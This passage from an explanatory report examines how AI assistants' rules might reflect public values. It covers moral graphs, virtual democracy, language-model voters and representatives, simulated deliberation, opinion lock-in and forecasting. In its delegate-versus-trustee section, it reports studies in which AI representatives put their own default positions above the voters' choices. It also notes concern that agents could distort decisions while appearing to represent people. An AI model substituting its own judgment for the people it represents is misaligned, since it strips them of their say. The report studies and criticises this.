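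The cards and judgments form the moral graph. Each card is a point, and an arrow runs from one card to another when most participants agree that the second value is wiser in a given situation and few think the reverse. In the example about a parent whose child is having trouble, participants thought it wiser to stir the child's curiosity than to rely on discipline. The developers planned to train an assistant on the values judged wisest in each situation.

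The participants agreed to a surprising degree. Seventy-one possible arrows had enough votes to be considered, and the developers dropped only two of them because people disagreed about the direction. Republicans and Democrats who started from different values often judged a third value wiser than either. Of the participants, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% had gained substantial respect for people on the other political side.

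The method addresses several objections to surveys. Participants say what an assistant should take into account, so nobody has to infer this from their opinions about policy. The method also links each value to a situation and records people's reasons. In the PLURAL example, a language model had to invent the reason why a Brazilian woman would advise against joining a strike. With this method, a chatbot would have asked her.

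But people may agree partly because the values are so general. People who disagree about abortion can all want the girl to have wise mentors, while one has a pastor in mind and another a doctor at a clinic. An assistant that replies to her has to suggest somebody, and they would disagree about whom. *OpenAI x DFT* accepts that people will always disagree about the exact response.

Framing could also matter. The chatbot's questions determine which considerations come to mind, and it writes the first draft of the card. The stories describe someone who has moved on from one value to another, which could encourage people to see the change as progress. Showing half of the participants the same story in reverse would be a simple way to test whether they still prefer the same value. If many participants approved of the change whichever direction they saw, much of the apparent agreement would come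 from the way the stories are told.

No one in the trial had used an assistant trained on the graph. The developers say that people will probably be less satisfied once the graph has consequences that some of them dislike. The participants also came from a paid online pool, like PRISM's, and were not a probability sample.

The moral graph also needs a separate conversation with every participant, so it can't cover nearly as many questions as a survey or an opinion model. A developer could combine the two by using an opinion model to find topics on which groups seem to disagree, then interviewing people about those topics to learn whether they hold different values or have only responded to different words.

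## Simulated citizens that vote or deliberate on an assistant's rules

An assistant may need hundreds of rules, such as when to give its own opinion or how firmly to warn a user about a risky investment, and its developer will keep revising them. Few people would agree to vote on every draft. Some researchers therefore propose modeling how people vote and letting the models vote in their place. Others want the models to discuss the options first, as members of a citizens' assembly would.

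### Virtual democracy

Voting by models of people, or virtual democracy, is older than today's language models. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied it to self-driving cars whose brakes have failed and that can't avoid killing someone. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million visitors had made 18 million choices between two such accidents. The system has four steps:

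1. People compare pairs of outcomes, which differ in features such as the number, age and sex of the victims.
2. The system learns from each person's choices how much weight β they give to each feature. It predicts that they will choose outcome x over outcome z with probability Φ(β · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. It merges all these models into one, because a car has only a split second to decide.
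4. When a new case comes up, the merged model predicts how the voters would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the voters' models are merged. Any rule that treats voters alike and options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will accept the option with the highest average value under the merged model. But merging also hides disagreement. The usual method, according to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), is to average the voters' weights, so if half the voters strongly want an assistant to share its opinions and half strongly object, the averaged voter is indifferent.

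Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) modelled each voter separately in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. They worked with a charity that decides which organisation receives each food donation. Its donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. Kahng and colleagues then asked which voting rules would give the same result on predicted ballots as on real ones. They proved that the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, is robust to prediction errors, and that rules based on majorities between pairs of options are not.

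Suppose voters rank ten possible rules for an assistant. 55% of them put rule X first and rule Y second, and the other 45% put Y first and X last. Models easily confuse adjacent options in a ranking, so suppose the model predicting these ballots swaps X and Y on 15% of the first group's ballots and makes no other mistakes.

| | Real ballots | Predicted ballots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters who rank X above Y | 55% | 47% |
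| Average Borda points for X | 4.95 | 4.87 |
| Average Borda points for Y | 8.45 | 8.53 |

The errors reverse the majority but barely change the Borda points. The Borda count is stable here, but it chooses Y even though most voters prefer X. A developer would need a reason besides stability to think that Y should win, for instance that nobody ranks it low.

The proof also assumes that the models make independent errors about different voters, so the risk of a wrong result falls quickly as voters are added. A single language model that simulates every voter is likely to make the same mistake about many of them. If it overestimates support for a cautious rule by ten points in every group, adding more simulated voters won't correct the error.

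### Language models as voters

The Moral Machine models need every option as a list of features, but language models can work from a written description, which suits an assistant's rules better. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) comes closest to testing a survey-trained voter. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, using prompts that described each person's demographic traits and politics, then tested the models on the other half.

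The most accurate model, a version of Llama 2, predicted 77% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much better than assuming that people always back their own side's candidate. But the models' only information about new voters was their traits, so they would always predict the same vote for two people with the same profile.

All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives' or centrists', and college graduates' choices more accurately than other people's. This affects how much each group's votes count, even though each person formally has one vote. Suppose a model predicts 80% of one group's votes correctly and 70% of another's, and its errors are random. If each group is unanimous, the first group's choice leads by 80 − 20 = 60 points in its predicted votes and the second's by 70 − 30 = 40, so the second group has a third less influence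 than the first.

Predicted votes were most useful as a supplement to real ones. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised this to about 75%. The gain shrank to between 7 and 10 percentage points when the sample included a quarter of the volunteers. The 267 volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, so the experiment shows only that a model can help reconstruct the preferences of the group it learned from.

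Voting also requires someone to write a list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) points out that many policy questions are too nuanced for a choice between a few alternatives. A voter might accept a rule against political opinions if it had an exception for factual corrections, but a simulated vote on the original wording would not reveal this.

### When a model counts as a representative

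In a discussion, a representative has to do more than pick an option. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a formal standard. They reject word-for-word imitation, since a representative can phrase a point differently without changing the decision, and small differences at each step can also add up over a long exchange. Their standard instead compares the results:

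E[g_i(ω) | people take part] = E[g_i(ω) | representatives take part].

Here ω is the group's decision, g_i(ω) is how much participant i values it, and E is the average over all the ways the discussion could go. The equality must hold for every participant and every decision procedure the representatives will face. If representatives replace people, each person should, on average, like the decision just as much.

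Jarrett and colleagues tested this with data from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models to write each person's critique from their opinion and the draft. One participant, commenting on a wealth tax, warned that a severe tax would drive the rich abroad. The larger fine-tuned model generated the same warning, while the smaller one generated only agreement with the draft.

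When fine-tuned models wrote one or all of a group's critiques, participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. It fell significantly when the models were not fine-tuned. These results are encouraging, but another model estimated the agreement, and participants had still written their own opinions, so the models did not have to infer them from scratch.

The standard also depends on how much influence each person has. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's critique, even the worst representative made fairly little difference, probably because the drafting model ignored unusual critiques. Similarly, if 60 people out of 100 favour a rule and a majority decides, a representative who votes against one person's wishes passes the test because the vote isn't close enough for the error to change the result. If a procedure ignored a minority completely,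 any model would count as a perfect representative of that minority's members. A developer should therefore also check whether the representative expresses the person's view when the decision doesn't depend on it.

### Agents that negotiate on people's behalf

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave representatives a larger role. An AI agent interviews a person about a policy, then represents them in a text discussion with four other agents. Another agent drafts the policy and revises it after each round. In most of their experiments, the researchers also simulated the people, generating 368 personas from US demographics.

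The first 1,000 discussions were about rules for swarms of AI agents working together. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, and 35 protected an agent that reports a problem. The personas agreed as early as the procedure allowed. They found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of other groups' policies. They disagreed too little for the task to show whose views prevailed.

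Anthis and colleagues therefore had the agents divide a budget between four competing priorities, such as tighter restrictions on AI in biology and more freedom for scientists. They measured influence as 100 minus the total variation distance between the persona's preferred budget and the group's. For example, someone who wants a 40/30/20/10 split and whose group settles on 25 for each priority scores 80. In 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence when they spoke later or when their personas included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Instructions to argue more logically had no significant effect, even though deliberation is supposed to reward good arguments.

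The main experiment mixed models from five companies. In it, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least, so access to a better model could amount to a stronger vote. Anthis and colleagues reran the experiment with five Gemini models, and that rerun gives a sense of the size of the other effects:

| Comparison | Increase in similarity to the persona's budget (points) |
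| --- | --- |
| Having an agent in the group, rather than being in another group | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words rather than 5 | about 3.4 |
| Lowest rather than highest cooperativeness | about 3.1 |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth rather than first | 1.8 |

An instruction to write at length thus had more than half the effect of being represented at all. People who care more about a topic may deserve more influence on it, but anyone who learned of this effect could exploit it, however much they cared. A developer could cap message length and vary the speaking order, though Anthis and colleagues haven't tested these measures.

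#### How people judged their agents

In the final experiment, 746 people recruited through Prolific each tried three ways of setting a budget. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent speak for them, and gave an interview to a single AI that then wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, their average satisfaction was 7.6 with taking part, 6.9 with an agent and 6.1 with the single AI. Most preferred taking part themselves, but they clearly preferred an agent to the single AI.

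Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Perceived fairness did not differ statistically significantly between agents and taking part. The 68% matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire that people completed after each process. Agents closed only a little over half of the gap on the ten-point scale, and about 40% on ratings given during the discussions.

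"Taking part" also meant talking to four AI agents, so the study didn't compare representatives with a discussion among people. Participants split evenly on which of the two they would prefer. They mostly felt their agents had represented them accurately, although one felt "steamrolled". Eighty percent of participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a process.

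People may pay less attention once the novelty wears off. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents interview their users, remember their views, and can then join discussions without them. Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions, but only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted.

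The opinions that agents wrote without consulting anyone probably needed correcting. Their average similarity was 0.745, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same four words. Low and colleagues had only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and those users may have been unusual. But we would expect different people's agents to write similar opinions if they fall back on the language model's own views when they know little about the user.

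### Whether simulated discussion resembles the real thing

Real deliberative polls can change people's first answers. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether simulated citizens could supply more considered answers cheaply.

They started with 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, who chose between two positions on each of eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. The main model, GPT-6-sol, missed national survey results by an average of 31 points, and the other five models missed by 23 to 31. Nearly every persona wanted the government to promote flexible working rather than raise parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Survey respondents were fairly evenly divided, so guessing 50% on every question would have missed by only about 9 points.

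The personas were no better on differences between groups. When one demographic group in the survey favoured a position more than another did, GPT-6-sol's personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51. Adding a detailed life story to the basic demographic traits didn't improve the average.

Jang and colleagues then put the personas in rooms of six, with three on each side, for three rounds of discussion. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides, depending on the question. They answered each other's points and gave reasons for both positions, as people do in a good discussion. In a control experiment, each agent wrote its contributions without seeing anyone else's, and in five of the six models the average division of opinion ended up nearly the same as it had with discussion. Other agents' arguments had some effect in individual rooms, but most of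 the change in opinion didn't require them.

A reader couldn't have spotted this from the transcripts. Two AI judges rated the isolated agents at least as highly as the real discussions for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Asking GPT-6-sol agents the question again, without any speaking, changed 16% of their answers. When an agent's first prompt stated its starting position, few agents changed sides, so how much a simulated public changes its mind may depend on one line in the prompt.

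#### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 a South Korean citizen panel deliberated on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before giving it any information, after presentations and reading, and after a three-day session. They published individual records from the first survey. Jang and colleagues used these records to build 498 agents for each model, giving each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party.

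| Share in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side | Real panel | Agents from six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any information | 57% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31–49% |

The real panel kept its majority for resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. Agents that wrote alone gave similar results, with 28% to 49% in favor of resuming. The models could state the real outcome when asked directly, but this didn't explain the mismatch, because giving the plant an invented name brought no model more than two points closer to the real result.

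Jang and colleagues also showed agents an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the prompt attributed the argument to another participant than when it gave no source. When the prompt attributed it to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% switched. People can also resist others' arguments, but few would change sides because of a statement falsely attributed to them.

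The simulation was simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations, questions and moderators. Jang and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. More capable models that reason for longer might respond to arguments differently.

#### How far this applies to survey-trained models

The agents in Jang and colleagues' and Anthis and colleagues' experiments were ordinary language models prompted with information about a person, in some cases including an interview, rather than survey-trained opinion models. The 31-point error is therefore a poor estimate of a survey-trained voter's error, since models fine-tuned on SubPOP matched real groups much more closely than prompted models did.

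The results on discussion are more relevant, because survey training doesn't teach a model how people respond to each other. SubPOP contains answers to questions but no record of anyone changing their mind after hearing an argument. A survey-trained model could give simulated citizens realistic starting opinions, but their discussion would still depend on the untested behaviour of the underlying model. When Jang and colleagues told the Shin-Kori agents their respondents' real first answers, the final shares came closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents stuck to the side they were given.

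Jang and colleagues suggest a less ambitious use, in which simulated discussions produce arguments for people to consider. The agents don't need to match the population for this, but someone would have to check that real groups would recognise the arguments as their own.

### Prediction is not participation

Even a perfect simulation would face the objection that it leaves people out. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew and colleagues, 2024) reviews proposals to replace human participants in research and product development with language models. The proposed benefits are lower costs and more diverse data. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people conflicts with the reasons for involving them, which include giving them a say and understanding them.

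Anthis and colleagues' experiment offers some support. If people preferred taking part only because their agents misrepresented them, those who thought their agent was accurate should have been as satisfied with it as with taking part. Yet ratings of accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. Perhaps people enjoyed the discussion itself or wanted the chance to change their minds during it, neither of which a more accurate agent would give them.

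Consent is a separate problem. The people who supplied comparisons for the food charity did so to help build its system, and they decided how much weight each group's votes should have. The Moral Machine's creators set it up to study how people make moral decisions, and Noothigattu and colleagues later realised that the data could be used to automate those decisions. A visitor who spent five minutes on the website became a voter without being asked. The same would be true of survey respondents whose answers trained a model to vote on an assistant's rules, and most of the people the model was supposed to represent would never have answered a survey.

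A simulated public also can't hold a developer to account. Real participants can reject the question, complain to a newspaper, notice that the organisers have left out the option they want, or ask why the final rules differ from what they voted for. Jarrett and colleagues say their representatives are meant for simulation, not as substitutes for human accountability, and Jang and colleagues argue against replacing a public with simulated participants in policy decisions. Low and colleagues worry that agents could distort decisions while giving the appearance of broad participation, without the people affected noticing.

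#### What real participation costs

AI companies have involved real people on a modest scale. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an assistant and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into 75 principles, which Sana and colleagues later used to judge their models. A model that Anthropic trained on the principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

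In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment team instead had more than 1,000 people from various countries compare possible responses from an assistant. The team checked their judgments against the company's published rules for its models and changed some of those rules where the two conflicted.

Both projects let people affect the rules in ways that a simulation of existing opinions would not. Participants in Anthropic's, for example, could propose a rule that no one at the company had considered. But the companies still chose the participants, the questions and what to do with the results. The projects also reached a tiny share of the people who use assistants, and each was run only once, while developers revise their rules all the time. On the many occasions when nobody organises such a project, a small group of employees usually decides. Anyone who rejects simulated citizens has to say what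 should happen in those cases.

Simulated votes could supplement real ones without replacing them. The average participant in Anthropic's project voted on fewer than 40 of the 1,100 statements, so most possible votes were missing. A model trained on the votes people cast could predict the rest, much as Gudiño-Rosero's models did in Brazil. The participants would know what their votes were for, and the organisers could check the predictions by asking some of them to vote on more statements.

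A developer could also use predictions to decide which rules most need a real vote. Suppose predicted support for a rule is off by an average of 9.4 points, as for the best SubPOP model, and the errors are normally distributed with no overall bias. A rule with predicted support of 54% would then have about a 37% chance of lacking a majority, compared with about 5% for a rule at 70%. A panel of citizens could vote on all the close cases and a random selection of the others. The results would show whether the model is less accurate on rules for assistants than on ordinary survey questions. The panel would also need to be able to add rules, since the model can only predict support for rules that someone has proposed.

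## Changing opinions and the risk of fixing present majorities

The worry that survey training would fix today's majorities in place combines three claims: the survey data are out of date, an assistant that repeats old opinions to a great many people will slow changes of opinion, and even a perfectly current survey shows only what people believe, not whether they are right. Newer surveys would solve the first problem but not the third.

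### How old the data are

The Pew surveys that Suh and colleagues list in SubPOP ran from June 2020 to July 2023, according to the field dates in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Datasets*. The 2020 surveys took place during the pandemic and asked about COVID-19 alongside their main topics. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL on the 2017–2022 round of the Integrated Values Survey, so its respondents answered between four and nine years ago.

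The test data are no newer. OpinionQA's questions date from April 2017 to July 2021, so anyone who tests a new assistant on it is comparing the assistant with Americans of at least five years ago. Part of any gap may come from changes in opinion since then rather than from bias in the assistant.

The age of survey data matters only where opinion has changed. The share of Americans who want more spending on education hardly changed in thirty years, but support for same-sex marriage more than doubled. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for Same-Sex Marriage Matches Record High*, 27% of Americans said in 1996, when Gallup first asked, that the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, and 67% said so in 2020. Support was 71% in 2022 and 2023. Ellerton (2026), in *Gallup Poll*, reports that it then fell to 68% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Republicans account for most of the fall. Their support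 dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats' support was 87% in both years.

A model that had learned the 2022 figures perfectly would now be wrong by 6 points for all adults and by 18 for Republicans. On a question with two answers, these errors are Wasserstein distances of 0.06 and 0.18. The best SubPOP model's average error was 0.094, on questions no newer than its training data. Some of the national change could be noise. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) gives the latest poll's margin of error as 4 points, so the 6-point fall is only slightly larger than the differences chance usually produces between two such polls. The Republican fall is much too large to be noise, since chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 10 points even if each poll reached only 300 Republicans.

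SubPOP's training examples are undated, so a model trained on them can't distinguish answers given in 2020 from those given in 2023, and a developer can't ask it about a particular year. Some questions make little sense without a date, such as one Suh and colleagues quote about whether the past couple of weeks' news has been good or bad for Donald Trump.

Suh and colleagues call changing opinions an open question, and none of their tests uses a survey later than the training data. Their General Social Survey questions come from 2022. Of the 14 Pew surveys behind their OpinionQA questions, 12 took place between 2017 and 2019, so the models were mostly predicting opinions from before their training surveys. They still did much better than prompting, which suggests that a gap of a few years does limited damage to accuracy on most questions. But past opinions are easier to predict than future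 ones, because the underlying language model was trained on text from those years, probably including news reports of the polls themselves, and has no text from after its training.

The missing test would take little effort, because the SubPOP models already exist and Pew has published data from more than 30 later surveys, up to May 2025. A researcher could have the models predict those answers and check whether the error grows from year to year, especially on questions that Pew has repeated and where opinion has changed.

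### Whether an assistant could slow change down

Old data would do more harm if an assistant's answers influenced the opinions that later surveys measure. A simple illustration shows how this could work. Let p be the percentage of people who hold an opinion, and m the percentage of the assistant's answers that express it. Each year p changes by

a(m − p) + d,

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull and d is the change that would happen without it. Suppose that 40% of people hold the opinion, that the share would otherwise rise by 1 point a year, and that a is 0.1, so the assistant's pull closes a tenth of the gap between the public and itself each year. All these numbers are invented.

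If the assistant stays at 40%, its pull grows as the public moves away from it. Once the public reaches 50%, the pull is 0.1 × (40 − 50) = −1 point a year. This exactly cancels the rise of 1 point a year, so opinion stalls at 50%.

A developer might instead keep retraining the assistant, but always on data that are five years old. When opinion is rising by a steady v points a year, the assistant is 5v points behind, so

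v = 1 − 0.1 × 5v,

which gives two thirds of a point a year. Opinion still gets to where it was going, but it takes half as long again. The table assumes that opinion had been rising by 1 point a year before the assistant arrived.

| Assistant | Share holding the opinion after 20 years (%) | After 40 years (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No influence | 60 | 80 |
| Fixed at 40%, a = 0.1 | 49 | 50 |
| Always five years behind, a = 0.1 | 53 | 66 |
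| Fixed at 40%, a = 0.01 | 58 | 73 |

The pull slows opinion change in either political direction. An assistant that learned the 27% support for same-sex marriage in 1996 would have slowed the later rise, and one that learned the 71% support in 2023 would have slowed the decline since then. A proportional assistant with perfectly current data would exert no pull, because m would equal p.

The last row of the table shows that the result depends heavily on a. If the pull is ten times weaker, even an assistant that nobody ever updates makes a difference of only 2 points in 20 years. It therefore matters whether the real value of a is closer to 0.1 or to 0.01.

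Existing evidence doesn't establish whether language models have lasting effects on people's opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models influenced people's opinions while helping them write, answering their searches or talking with them. Much of this work took place in laboratories, and a shift measured at the end of a session is little evidence of what remains a year later. Qiu and colleagues also point out that influence isn't necessarily harmful or irreversible.

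#### When people and models learn from each other

Qiu and colleagues focused on influence that runs both ways between people and AI. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes noisy measurements of it and combines them with the AI's estimate. The AI forms its estimate from the beliefs that people report and broadcasts it to everyone. People then count their own evidence twice, because they treat the AI's estimate as independent confirmation when it already includes the beliefs they reported.

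Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group becomes confident in a false value when

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise arrives at the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. That looks like a low bar, and with millions of users it would be lower still, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. And because it assumes that there is a true value to find, it fits false beliefs about vaccines better than disagreements about marijuana.

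They then simulated the process with 100 agents, all run on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. In every round, another copy of the model, acting as an expert, combined all their opinions into one view and broadcast it, and the agents revised their own. On each of four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. Their opinions on the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg started out divided, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds had gathered at about 0.9.

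People probably would not do the same. An accurate summary of a divided group gives nobody a reason to move to an extreme, so at least some of the movement probably came from the language model's tendencies, as in the Korean experiments on simulated deliberation.

Qiu and colleagues also studied real conversations using the WildChat dataset, which covers about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The website switched to a newer version of one of these models on three dates, and each time the trend in variety shifted downward. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates,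 but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues describe this as the first real-world evidence of such a feedback loop, but they call it preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. The evidence also relates only indirectly to the worry that present majorities will become fixed. People who write about a narrower range of subjects may disagree about them as much as ever, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's opinions moved towards the model's.

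An AI company could estimate *a* much more directly by giving a random half of its users an assistant trained on older opinion data and surveying everyone a year later. Users would have to agree to this, since the experiment might change their political opinions. Qiu and colleagues suggest a version for outside researchers, in which volunteers install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's responses.

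### What a majority can't settle

Suppose a developer in 1996 had a perfect opinion model, which predicted that 27% of Americans supported same-sex marriage. An assistant that followed the majority would have argued against it in every conversation, and one that matched the distribution of opinion would have supported it in about 27% of them. Thirty years later, most Americans think the first assistant would have been wrong every time. If the question has a right answer, either the majority of 1996 or the majority of 2026 was mistaken, and neither survey could have shown which.

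Minority views can become majority views as generations replace each other. If 2% of adults die each year and as many young people come of age, and 30% of those who die but 80% of those who come of age hold an opinion, its support rises by 0.02 × (80 − 30) = 1 percentage point a year without anybody changing their mind. In 2024 Gallup expected support for same-sex marriage to start growing again at some point in coming decades if young people remained more supportive than their elders. People also change their minds. Gallup observed in 2021 that older adults, who had once resisted same-sex marriage, had come to support it too. Political leaders play a part as well, and Gallup notes that the recent decline in support for same-sex marriage came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes.

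Persuasion requires people to hear the minority's case, and the rule that an assistant follows affects how often they do. A proportional assistant keeps a minority view at its current share of the conversation. Majority choice removes the view altogether, even if the developer runs a new survey every day. In the earlier illustration, an opinion held by 40% would then face an assistant that never expresses it, so m is 0. Instead of rising by 1 point in the first year, support changes by

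0.1 × (0 − 40) + 1 = −3 points,

and it eventually settles at 10%. An opinion that starts at 51% would gain almost 6 points in the first year, because the assistant would always express it. The difference between 49% and 51%, which is well within the error of any stand-in, could decide whether an opinion spreads or nearly disappears.

Defenders of survey training can reply that paid raters and company employees also live in the present, so an assistant that learns from them will absorb the blind spots of their time too. This is correct, and it means the objection is no reason to go back to rater pools. But it doesn't give polls any authority. When a legislature passes a law by majority vote, people who disagree have some obligation to accept it because they could take part in the debate and can campaign for its repeal. Pew respondents aren't making a decision on anyone's behalf when they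 answer a survey.

#### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether representatives should do what their constituents want. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes for what they judge to be best. Edmund Burke, the British politician, took the trustee's side in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them. James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, gave a reason for caution about relying on trustees: "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

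A survey-trained opinion model is designed to act as a delegate. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model acts as a trustee instead. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then decided how each voter should vote on proposals that experts broadly agree about, such as adding fluoride to drinking water, and on contested ones, such as raising the minimum wage.

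As a delegate, the model simply predicted the voter's choice. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no". In one version it did this for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the estimates as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅.

The vote went to the option with the higher total. When α is 1, the distant future counts as much as the present, and a smaller α gives it less weight. For example, suppose a "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the five later periods, while a "no" scores 55 throughout. With α = 1, "yes" wins 340 to 330. With α = 0.5, "no" wins about 108 to 98.

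Trustees that gave the long term its full weight were more likely to side with the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested proposals, however, the trustees moved towards whatever the model itself favoured when nobody had described a voter to it. Agreement with this default position rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. The defaults leaned liberal, so some voters' choices changed much more than others':

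| Imaginary voters | Delegate's votes that match the model's default (%) | Trustee's votes that match it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 19 | 62 |
| Independents | 78 | 81 |
| Democrats | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed decisions and faithful representation. Their results on expert topics may be less encouraging than they look, because every model's default position already agreed with the experts. A trustee that ignored the voter and used the default would have scored just as well. To tell whether considering the voter's long-term interests helps, one would need a topic on which the model's default is wrong. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check their predicted votes or estimated interests.

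An assistant that acts as a trustee could at least support a minority view that deserves to win. But the experiment suggests that it would mostly support its own default, which also comes from present-day text and raters. If so, trustees would replace the current majority's views with those of a few AI models. Fulay and colleagues warn that this could concentrate power in the companies that provide the models.

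### Newer surveys and forecasts

The obvious remedy for old data is to run new surveys. Pew conducts about 20 a year, but outsiders have to wait for the data. In January 2025, the newest data that Suh and colleagues could download came from a survey completed in August 2023. In the illustration with a = 0.1, a lag of 18 months would slow change from 1 point a year to 0.87, and training and releasing the assistant would add to the lag. A developer could also include each survey's date in the training prompt so that the model could learn how answers change. Three years of Pew data is too little for that, but the General Social Survey has repeated some of its questions since the 1970s.

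If assistants influence opinion, a new survey partly measures the effect of the previous version, and the developer then trains the next version on it. This problem gets worse as more people use assistants. Qiu and colleagues point out that current alignment methods treat human feedback as something AI can't influence. To estimate this effect, pollsters could compare people who use assistants a lot with people who don't, but these groups differ in many other ways.

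A developer might try to forecast changes in opinion. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant that only keeps up with changing values still tends to reinforce the status quo. They fine-tuned language models on texts from each century between the 13th and the 21st to stand in for the people of the time. An assistant then learned from each century's model in turn. In the simplest approach, it adopted the latest century's preferences. The alternatives extrapolated from past changes, either in a straight line (first order) or along a curve that lets change speed up or slow down (second order).

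Qiu and colleagues scored the assistants by how similar their values were to those of the historical models on 19 dimensions. The table gives each approach's best score across training methods.

| Test | Following | First-order forecast | Second-order forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching the values of the time | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.75 |
| Matching later values | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Moving simulated people towards later values | 38.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

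An assistant that made no forecast scored best at matching later values. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, second-order forecasting beat following on that test by 29.5 to 23.3, but with DPO it did slightly worse. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory, and they found that their historical models had limited success in reflecting how values had changed. A developer can also learn little about the next three years from an interval of a century.

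Opinion on same-sex marriage shows how forecasts can fail. Support rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2023, or about 1.6 points a year. A developer who extended that trend would have predicted 76% support for 2026, 11 points above the true figure. A developer who kept using the 2023 figure would have been off by 6 points. Gallup did not foresee the decline either. In 2021 it said most Republicans had come to support same-sex marriage, and it cited the trend as an example of how fast a new consensus can form.

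Even a perfect forecast would not answer the moral objection. *ProgressGym* makes no assumption about which direction counts as progress, and its measure of progress gives higher scores for being closer to later values, with more weight on the more distant future. An assistant in a society that was about to become crueller would therefore score well by becoming cruel early. People who regard the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage as a step backwards would not want an assistant to have made that shift early, even though the abolition of slavery makes later values look like a good guide.

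### Making room for minority views

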